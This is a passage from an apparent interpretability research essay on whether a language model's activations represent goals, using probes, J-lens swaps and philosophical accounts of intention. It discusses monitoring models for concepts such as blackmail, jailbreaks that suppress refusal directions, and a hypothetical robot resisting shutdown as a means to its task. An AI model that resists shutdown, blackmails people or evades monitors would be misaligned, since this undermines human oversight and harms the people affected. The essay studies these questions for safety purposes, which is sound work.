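The lookup can also happen after the name. Hochman and colleagues cite work by Chughtai and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) in which, when the relation follows the name, deeper layers retrieve the attribute at the relation or at the final token. An attribute that first appears there, after the model has processed the question, is less likely to go unused than one that appeared at "Jordan".

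### Retrieval from the context

The simplest retrieval from the context is copying. If "John Smith" occurs early in a text and "John" appears again, an attention head called an induction head raises the probability of "Smith". When a text describes several people, the model must also track who has which trait. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with binding ID vectors, which work like matching tags on an entity and its attribute. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models combine three kinds of binding information, which let them find an item by its position in the list, by the word that goes with it, or by a direct pointer to it.

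Retrieval from the context can happen at a different time from retrieval at a famous name. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* looked at texts in which the situation changes. The models collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than keeping an updated picture of the situation from token to token. If all retrieval from the context worked this way, a retrieved concept would usually be one that the model was about to use.

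It doesn't hold for all of it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that models copy information about one character onto the tokens that describe the next, before any question arrives. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Four sentences per character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, and the team read the activations of Qwen3-32B at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64. An ordinary linear probe would use one weight matrix for the traits. Theirs had several, called slots, and a router that chose between them for each character $e$ at each token $t$:

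$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\,W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

The probe's task was to identify the trait of every character so far, including those the text had moved on from. With one slot it was right 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.11$), so "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" lie along quite different directions. Accuracy was much lower for characters further back, except for the first one in the list.

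Bogdan and Lindsey also tested how the model uses these copies, with lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or had to name the tall character, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer. Patching Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's height from them. But when the question was who came after Alice, patching the following character's tokens shifted the answer. Steering the model's representation of the previous character's trait could also make it report a conflict between neighbours. The model thus uses the copy on Bob's tokens to relate Bob to Alice, but apparently not to answer questions about Alice alone.

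In the story about the accountant and the dog, *accountant* may be present in the format for an earlier character while the model processes the dog. A probe trained on the formats for both current and earlier characters could identify it as belonging to someone other than the dog, but a probe trained only on characters under discussion might miss it. Bogdan and Lindsey make the related point that automatic feature labels usually come from the immediate context, so they may be wrong for features that carry information about an earlier character.

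The format shows whose trait it is, but not whether the model is planning to write it. The format may also differ in newer models. Sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" seem to require two bindings at one token, and Qwen3-32B did little better than chance on questions about them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered most of these questions correctly, by a mechanism nobody has yet identified.

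### Recall that the model uses

To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model can first retrieve *France* and then use it to retrieve *Paris*. *France* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is active only as an intermediate step, as *Texas* was when an earlier Claude model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The spider and ant swap described earlier was one of a larger set of tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step factual prompts and swapped the J-lens vector of each unspoken intermediate for that of a random alternative from the same category. A swap succeeded if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the new intermediate. This happened on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

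Swapping J-lens vectors could change the model's answer even if the model normally relies on something else. To test this, the team built a separate vector for each intermediate by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways, then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping that part alone changed the answer on 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder changed it on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the team also held the J-space part fixed. For these prompts, most of the causal effect therefore came from the small part that the lens can read.

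The swaps also work when the prompt names the concept. When prompts asked for the capital, language and continent of France, swapping *France* for *China* made the model give China's instead. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap.

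### France, Paris and "Frenchness"

Changing *France* and getting a different capital looks like proof that the model went through *France*. Nanda offers another explanation. The vectors for France and Paris may share a general direction for Frenchness, with a second direction marking one as a country and the other as a capital:

$$u_{\text{France}} \approx u_{\text{French}} + u_{\text{country}}, \qquad u_{\text{Paris}} \approx u_{\text{French}} + u_{\text{capital}}$$

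The model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the prompt wants a capital, and add the two. It would never need to identify the country first. Replacing *France* with *China* would still change the answer, because

$$u_{\text{Paris}} + (u_{\text{China}} - u_{\text{France}}) \approx u_{\text{Chinese}} + u_{\text{capital}} \approx u_{\text{Beijing}}$$

On this explanation, though, swapping *Paris* for *Beijing* adds almost exactly the same difference, $u_{\text{Chinese}} - u_{\text{French}}$, so the two swaps should be about equally effective at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared them in Sonnet 4.5 and found that the swap of the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda considers the shared direction unlikely because at some layers changing the intermediate does much more than changing the answer. The same result counts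 against a cruder version, in which the France vector happens to resemble the Paris vector and so acts as a weak substitute for it.

This is good evidence about the typical case in Sonnet 4.5, but it comes only from trials where the swap succeeded, and individual prompts may differ. When Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer was consistently more effective than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and included pairs that are linearly related, like France and Paris. If so, the parallel shortcut exists, and whether a model uses it depends on the model and the question.

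Such a shortcut is less likely to explain the arithmetic result. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens in Opus 4.5 showed 21 reaching the top first, then 42, then 49. Patching experiments confirmed that these values mattered at the depths where the lens showed them. It is hard to see what shared direction would produce that order. The arithmetic result did not replicate in Qwen either, though Nanda says experimental error or a weaker model could be why.

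### Why a causal effect is not yet a goal

Suppose the model retrieves *France* and uses it to find *Paris*. *France* now passes the test that idle concepts fail, because changing it changes the output. But it still isn't a goal-directed representation. It stands for a fact about champagne, and the model can use it without aiming to bring France about or write the word. Swapping it changes whatever the model derives from it, whether that is a capital, a language or a continent.

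The same holds for concepts that a monitor would flag. If a researcher swapped *extortion* for *bribery* while a model was helping a lawyer with an extortion case, the model would presumably cite a different law. That would show that *extortion* causally affected the legal advice, but it would not be evidence that the model was planning to extort anyone. Evidence for a goal has to come from the steps leading up to an outcome, as when changing a planned rhyme also changes the words before it.

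## What makes a representation goal-directed

A retrieved fact such as *France* and a goal can both change a model's output, so the difference between them must lie in how they change it. Philosophers have long studied the closely related question of how an intention to do something differs from a belief that it will happen.

### Direction of fit

In an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit, and John Searle used it to classify what people do with words, such as stating and ordering. A belief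 should match the world, like the detective's list, while an intention should make the world match it, like the shopper's.

An outcome fulfils an intention only if it matches the intention and the intention caused it. If a woman intends to raise her arm and somebody else hoists it with a rope, her arm is up but she hasn't done what she intended.

The same distinction applies to *accountant*. Suppose *accountant* is active in a model after it reads about the bookkeeper, and the model then reads in the next sentence that the person is an auditor. The activation was wrong and should change. But if the model was going to write "accountant" after "She works as" and something makes it write "lawyer", the error is in the output, which failed to match the activation.

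A researcher can create a mismatch between an activation and the text to see which one changes, since the vector alone doesn't show which one ought to. Suppose the activation represents *accountant* and the researcher forces the model to write "a" instead of "an". If *accountant* fades and *lawyer* replaces it, the activation has adjusted to the text, whereas if the model continues with "chartered accountant", the text has adjusted to the activation.

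### Predictions that cause what they predict

Millikan (1995) argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that some states have both directions of fit at once. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call informs them that there is food and also gets them to come. The call presumably leads straight to the action, without the chicks forming a belief about the food, combining it with a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

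Millikan suggests that human intentions also both describe and direct. A firm intention to go to Paris on Friday guides someone there, and if a friend invites them to dinner that evening, they can use the same intention to predict that they will be away. A second, purely descriptive copy would be wasteful. Unlike the hen's call, which has two different contents ("here's food" and "come here"), an intention describes the same action that it directs.

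Next-word predictors are a hard case because their predictions can either be corrected to match a text or help produce it. During pretraining, the text already exists, and when a prediction is wrong, the training process changes the weights to fit the text better. During generation, the software that runs the model picks a word from the predicted distribution and adds it to the text. A prediction that the next words will be "an accountant" then helps to produce those words, although the weights and the computation may be exactly the same as when the model predicts existing text.

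On Millikan's theory, whether a representation is goal-directed, or "directive", depends on its history. A state is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it towards producing what it represents. Its function is, roughly, what earlier states of its kind did that explains why the system still makes them. The theory wasn't written for language models but extends to them fairly naturally. Pretraining would give activations only a descriptive function, because it favours whatever helps to match existing text. Reinforcement learning favours outputs for their results, so it could add a directive function. A model trained both ways could have either kind, so the status of any particular activation would remain open. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), objects that theories like Millikan's make every representation both descriptive and directive. If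 so, calling an activation both wouldn't help to pick out the goals.

The forced "a" is more informative. A model that was only forecasting "accountant" should change its forecast, whereas a model that intended to say the word should find another way to reach it, such as "chartered accountant". But a model that only predicts what a human author would write could also continue this way, because it may infer that the author still means to say "accountant". A separate test is needed to determine whether the goal is the model's or the author's.

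### Conditions for representing something

All of this assumes that the activation represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) develops tests for three conditions drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

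The information condition concerns the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activation $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so a low enough loss on new inputs shows that the activations carry information about the property.

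The use condition calls for an ablation that lowers the system's performance by removing this information and nothing else. But nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention $a$ to make every plausible probe $g$ less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

A plausible probe is accurate and might decode information the way the model does, for instance because it is linear and no larger than necessary. It is also difficult to change one piece of information in an activation without affecting the rest. An activation that shows whether a noun is singular may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and damaging that structure could produce the same errors as changing the noun's number.

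Misrepresentation matters because explanations of failure rely on it. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher blames this on the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can stand for *verb* when the word is a noun. Information alone can't account for this kind of error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person in prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the object as those of somebody without the glasses.

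*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the other two but argues that a test for representation can leave out the misrepresentation condition, because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Either way, the condition needs changing for goals, because an unfulfilled plan to write "accountant" isn't an error about anything.

Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may represent grasping because it can lead to different finger movements, depending on the object and on where the hand starts. The firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, so it is a mere trigger. The state's contribution must also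 be specific to the outcome, so parts of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced during a throw don't represent throwing.

For a language model, this condition would exclude an activation that only ever makes "accountant" the next word. It would allow one that can lead to "an accountant", "a chartered accountant" or "someone who checks the books, in short an accountant". The activation doesn't have to lead to all of these phrasings, as long as it would if circumstances required it.

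The weak point of this account is that it is unclear what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as two behaviours, even the heart would represent a goal. Zina Ward suggests that the purpose of an explanation may determine how finely to divide behaviours, but representation then depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The problem is worse with text, where any change of wording could count as a different behaviour. A convincing test would have to block one way of reaching the goal and show that the model uses another.

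### Intended outcomes and side effects

An action usually has many effects, and the agent may foresee some of them without aiming at them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a causal definition to separate intended effects from those that are only foreseen. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good for the agent. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

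To see how this works, suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. His utilities are then as follows:

| What would happen whatever Bob does | Bob lights the fire | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is guaranteed | 6 | 0 |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 6 | 10 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 6 | 0 |

If the money were guaranteed, Bob would do better without the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. In symbols, let $\pi$ be what the agent did, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. The outcomes $Y$ are intended if

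$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The subscript means that $Y$ is held at the value it would have had under $\pi$. For the money the inequality reads $6 \le 10$, and for the car $6 \le 0$. Without the clause about smaller sets, the car would get in alongside the money, since guaranteeing both also makes the fire pointless.

The full definition also excludes outcomes that happen by luck. If a recommender algorithm maximises watch time and a user happens to fall asleep with the app on, the extra minutes don't count as intended.

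An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and, if necessary, to resist being switched off, since it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. This matters for monitoring because a model is more likely to use blackmail as a means than to value it for its own sake. An agent can also foresee harm without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and continues after learning that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he doesn't intend to harm them. A monitor that checked only for intended outcomes would miss this kind of harm.

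Researchers rarely know a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which they guarantee an outcome and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. In one test, a user who thought they might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance there.

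The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was about. Usually, the only way to guarantee an outcome from outside a language model is to state it in the prompt, and that statement brings its own associations. Intervening on activations avoids the extra sentence, though the new activation may bring associations too.

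### A graded list of claims

The definition by Ward and colleagues can be used to tell whether behaviour aims at an outcome, but it doesn't locate the aim in any activation. Harding's conditions connect an activation to behaviour but don't distinguish a goal from a useful fact. Together with Zina Ward's condition, they yield a series of possible claims about an active concept, from weakest to strongest.

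| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A probe or lens finds it on new inputs, more strongly than in matched mentions | The model retrieved it but doesn't use it |
| The model uses it | Removing or swapping it changes the output, and control changes of the same size don't | It is a fact from which the model derives something else |
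| It brings about an outcome | Adding it makes the outcome it stands for more likely, and removing it makes that outcome less likely | It triggers one fixed response |
| It adjusts the steps | When one route is blocked, the same state leads to another route, and the steps stop if the outcome is guaranteed | The goal is that of a person in the text |
| The goal is the system's own | The state controls what the system itself does, including when the text attributes the goal to nobody | The state is an option that the system is still weighing |

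The representation of *France* in the champagne prompt supports only the claim that the model uses the concept. In forward planning, a state causes a later word, which is evidence that the state brings about an outcome. In backward planning, the state also shapes the words in between, which is some evidence that it adjusts the steps toward that outcome.

### Thermostats, habits and rejected plans

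A simple thermostat meets a surprising number of the criteria in the table. Its set point is easy to read, and turning the dial changes the temperature of the room to match. If the sun warms the room, the thermostat switches the heater off, so it would count as intending the temperature under the behavioural definition. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

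By contrast, Zina Ward's condition excludes the thermostat, because it has no other way to warm the room if the heater breaks. Ward rules out the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine through a fixed mechanical linkage, for the same reason. The evidence for adjusting the steps should therefore include both tests, because a system that merely stops when the outcome is guaranteed may be just a feedback loop.

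A trained habit can look like a goal as long as circumstances stay the same. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. One agent learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Because guaranteeing the agent the coin didn't change its behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course when the coin moved, although the two agents would have behaved much the same on the usual levels.

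The agent that ignored the coin may have had a goal of reaching the end of the level, or only a habit of moving right. Testing it on a level where the route to the end goes left for a while would help to distinguish the two. An activation can therefore be part of a habit with respect to one outcome and part of a goal with respect to another, so anyone who claims to have found a goal should name the outcome.

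Rejected plans are harder to classify. Suppose a model considers blackmail while reasoning about a task, then decides against it. *Blackmail* is decodable, and the model uses it, because the concept leads to reasons for refusing. Steering towards *blackmail* might even make the model send a threat, but that would show what the representation can do when a researcher strengthens it, not what it did in the original run, where the model sent no threat.

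The representation of a plan may look the same whether the model adopts the plan or rejects it. Millikan cites evidence that imagining a movement and making it partly involve the same area of the brain, and a suggestion that people imagine without acting by inhibiting the normal connections to motor pathways. If something similar happens in language models, the difference between considering a plan and adopting it would lie in later layers and tokens, and measuring the concept's strength would miss it.

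One sign of a decision is that other choices start to depend on it. Someone who intends to be in Paris on Friday, and isn't just considering the trip, turns down a dinner at home that night. Likewise, a model that has decided on blackmail might save the incriminating email or avoid alerting its target. Researchers could test for this by removing the representation of the suspected plan and checking whether these preparations stop. A single reading taken while the model is still weighing the option can't show what it will decide.

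### Whose goal it is

Suppose a model is writing a thriller in which a blackmailer wants money from a banker. The user says that the banker has changed his phone number, and in the next scene the blackmailer sends a letter instead of calling. An activation that represents *the banker pays* may be decodable, used, effective and flexible about means. It would then pass every test in the table except the one for whose goal it is, because the model is only writing a character who has that goal.

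The direction of an activation may not show whose goal it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found in 2026 that the same directions in a language model encode an emotion regardless of who has it. If goals work the same way, an *intent to deceive* direction would respond to a lying character, a lying user and a lying model alike. Millikan describes similar sharing in monkeys, whose premotor cortex contains cells that fire both when a monkey is about to grasp food and when it sees another monkey do so. The same state can represent what another monkey is doing and direct the monkey's own action.

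Information about the owner may still exist elsewhere in the activation. Bogdan and Lindsey's slots, for instance, distinguished characters by their order in the text, but a monitor would need to distinguish all of those characters from the system writing about them.

Role-play makes it hard to tell whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A model that is playing a blackmailer and can send real emails might send a real threat, even if the goal belongs only to the character.

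For this reason, it seems better to assign a goal by what it controls than by whose name the text attaches to it. In the thriller, the activation controls sentences about a banker, while in the agent with an email account, a similar activation might control whether the system sends a message. A researcher could test this by attributing the same plan to a fictional character, to the user and to nobody in particular, and replacing the plan with another in each case. If the replacement changes the story but never the system's own actions, the goal is the character's. If it also changes which emails the system sends, the system has the goal in the sense that matters for safety, whatever role it is playing.

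### Whether "intent" is the right word

Ward and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". These words suggest a lasting subject with its own point of view, and a representation's causal effect on the next few words doesn't establish that such a subject exists.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues more specifically that a language model's internal states are not beliefs. Their function is to help the model its training data, which is text, so they should be judged by how well they do that, even if the text is false. Beliefs should instead be judged by whether they are true. The argument also covers states that represent the world, because representing something isn't the same as believing it. One could similarly argue that the states aren't intentions, because their function is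 to predict text about outcomes and not to bring the outcomes about.

The argument is strongest for a model that has only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning can reward a coding model when its program passes the tests, and training then strengthens the states that helped make the program work. The standard of success for those states no longer comes only from text.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, so the material and the training history needn't matter. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents, which use a language model to choose actions, can have both. On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An agent can meet that condition without any particular activation representing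 the outcome. More demanding theories require an internal structure that represents what the agent believes or wants, so evidence from activations is essential for them.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps predict its behavior. By the same reasoning, attributing an intent to a language model is useful only in the situations where doing so helps predict what the model does. A person who intends to deceive a colleague will usually still intend to after the subject changes, but a model may lose the corresponding disposition when someone rewrites the system prompt. A claim about a model's intent should therefore state the contexts in which researchers tested the model.

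## Readable, used and acted on

A probe that finds *accountant* in an activation supports only the weakest claim in the table above, that the concept is decodable. The model may not use the concept, since training doesn't always remove information that a task doesn't need. The probe is also a trained classifier, so some of what it seems to find in the model may come from the probe's own training.

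### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers met both problems when they used probes to study what language models had learned about grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might read those categories from the activations, or it might have memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to tell the difference. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language corresponds to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They then compared the two accuracies:

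$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If selectivity is low, even high probe accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. For *accountant*, a researcher could sort occupations into two random groups and check whether the probe learns to separate them as easily as it learns to separate financial occupations from the rest.

Even a highly selective probe may decode information that the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples chosen to have the same value of a grammatical property, such as tense. The property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, but probes could still decode it from the trained models well above chance.

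Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use by removing the information. A researcher trains a linear classifier for the property, projects its direction out of the activations, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions, the whole operation is

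$$h \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

The model then predicts words from the altered activations. If its predictions get worse by more than they do when the researcher removes the same number of random directions, the model was relying on something in the removed part. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much removing it worsened the model's predictions.

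### Information that behaviour doesn't reflect

A model's behaviour can differ greatly from what a probe can read in its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy by about the middle layer. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so always guessing the same class scores 50%.) Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of about 1,000 unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its willingness to answer barely depended on whether there was an answer. The unanswerable questions it answered even lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" side than those it declined.

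The answerable questions came from existing question-answering benchmarks, while the unanswerable ones came from a separate collection that included subjective, hypothetical and contradictory questions. A probe might therefore tell the two groups apart by style or subject, and the experiment had no bag-of-words baseline to rule this out. The behavioural score is also rather strict. It counts sensible speculation about life in 2100 as a failure to abstain, although such an answer isn't obviously a mistake. These results are not enough to conclude that the model knows it can't answer and bluffs.

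*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides a better controlled example. It examines whether users who show a model something they have made want recognition or criticism. The intent is the user's, so for the model it is a fact about someone else rather than a goal of its own. As a first, lexical control, both versions of a message ended with identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before them differed, with eight phrasings for each intent. Kwon trained the probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth. Under these conditions, a bag-of-words classifier scored 48%, which is chance, while the probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24.

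The second control tested whether the probe might only have learned to detect instructions, since "Be blunt" is an instruction and "I'm proud of this one" isn't. Kwon wrote a version in which both kinds of user gave an instruction, such as "please just celebrate this with me" or "be blunt". Probes scored between 90% and 100% in four models. The bag-of-words classifier rose to 69%, so this version's wording gave away some information, but the first version had already shown that the probe could work without such clues. When the user stated no preference and only the context suggested one, as with a birthday present for the user's mother or a piece for a portfolio, probes scored 87% to 95% across six models, compared with 65% for bag-of-words.

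Qwen2.5-3B followed the user's wish for recognition in 65% of its replies and gave unrequested feedback in the rest. Two other models followed the wish in 57% and 60% of replies, and the remaining three did so in 82% to 93%. All six represented the user's intent equally well by the probe's standard, so the probe could not have predicted which models would act on it.

Kwon describes the intent as discarded, which is a little too strong. Llama-3.1-8B offered feedback on 43% of messages from users who wanted recognition and 68% of messages from users who asked for criticism, so what the user wanted did affect the replies, but not enough. It is also unclear whether the replies depended on the direction the probe found or on some other trace of the same sentence. Finding out requires an intervention.

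### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The same gap matters more when the information is that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open models. The direction may not represent the model's judgement that a request is harmful, even though it came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

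Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed template text that follows it, just before the reply. Activations at the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request, while those at the second mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. Steering with a direction from the first position made the model judge harmless requests to be harmful, whereas steering with one from the second made it refuse them without much change in that judgement. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

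A monitor that reads the judgement would therefore flag some jailbroken requests that the model fails to refuse, but it couldn't predict which requests the model would refuse. A monitor that reads the refusal direction instead would predict refusals but miss those jailbroken requests. Neither monitor would show that a model planned to do harm.

### Used for what?

Even after an intervention, the claim that "the model uses this concept" is incomplete, because a model can use a concept for one task but not another while processing the same text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this clearly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never included the word "Spanish", followed by one of several tasks, and swapped the J-lens vector for *Spanish* with the one for *French* on the tokens of the question. In a second experiment,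 the hidden quantity was the number of characters in a line of text, and the swap changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties.

| Task | Is the concept in the J-lens readout? | What the swap does |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Nothing, and the model writes fluent Spanish |
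| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Nothing, and the model still notices a French sentence |
| Say how long the line is | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at more positions | "F" becomes "S" |
| Continue the text with the same line width | No | Nothing |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for all the language tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it. In the line-length experiment, the count appeared in the readout only when the model had to report it or work something out from it, although the model broke its lines in roughly the right place either way.

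In this experiment, the nameable concept *Spanish* controlled what the model said about the passage and what it inferred from it, but not the language in which it wrote. This doesn't show that the model can continue a Spanish text without representing the language at all. The team changed one pair of directions, and only on the question, so later tokens could still attend to the Spanish words. The model presumably gets the language of its continuation from those words, or from some part of the activations that the J-lens doesn't read.

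That result is a concern for monitoring. Suppose a researcher asks an agent what it is planning, finds *blackmail* in the readout, swaps it for *apology* and gets a different answer. The swap would show that the model uses the concept to report on its plans, but the agent might still send the same emails. The researcher could find out only by testing whether the swap changes the emails.

Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on depth. In one task, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model needed a concept's J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but needed them only in later layers to name it. A researcher who intervened at only one depth would have missed one of these uses.

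### An objection that the model doesn't voice

A concept can even appear to contradict what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then prefilled the first few words of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Straight after "Option A" or "Option B", the all-caps token "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, but much more weakly in the base model.

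Three controls show that this is more than a reaction to any awkward prefill. "BUT" was much weaker when the prefilled answer was the option the model preferred, when it contained a factual error such as a wrong capital city, and when it attributed an implausible preference to someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing higher food prices. Words such as "despite" and "although" were less specific, since they also appeared for the errors and the implausible preferences.

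In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. It backtracked once, to say that it had no preferences. But when the prefilled answer was a factual error or an implausible preference, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, and it argued for the answer only 3% of the time.

The team interprets "BUT" as an internal objection that the model doesn't write out. That fits the controls, but the objection doesn't look like a plan to object, since the model corrected itself far more often in the conditions where "BUT" was weaker. As a prediction of what the model would write next, "BUT" would almost always have been wrong. It might still have a smaller effect, perhaps by making the argument less confident. To find out, a researcher would have to remove "BUT" and compare the arguments that follow.

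### Damage and dormant pathways

Interventions have problems of their own. When a researcher removes a direction, the later layers may receive an activation unlike any they met in training. The output may then change because the model needed the concept, or because the altered vector has disrupted everything that comes after it. Superposition makes this worse, since removing *accountant* also removes a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. One remedy is to set the component along a direction $v$ of length 1 to its average value $\mu$ over other texts instead of to zero:

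$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h - \mu)\,v$$

Replacing a representation with a specific alternative usually gives stronger evidence that the model uses it than damaging it does, because researchers can predict the new answer and not just that the answer will get worse. For example, if they replace *spider* with *ant*, the number of legs the model gives should change to 6.

If ablation is the only option, its effects should at least differ between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next words, because removing it would have directly affected the output. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on grade-school maths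 problems fell considerably less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

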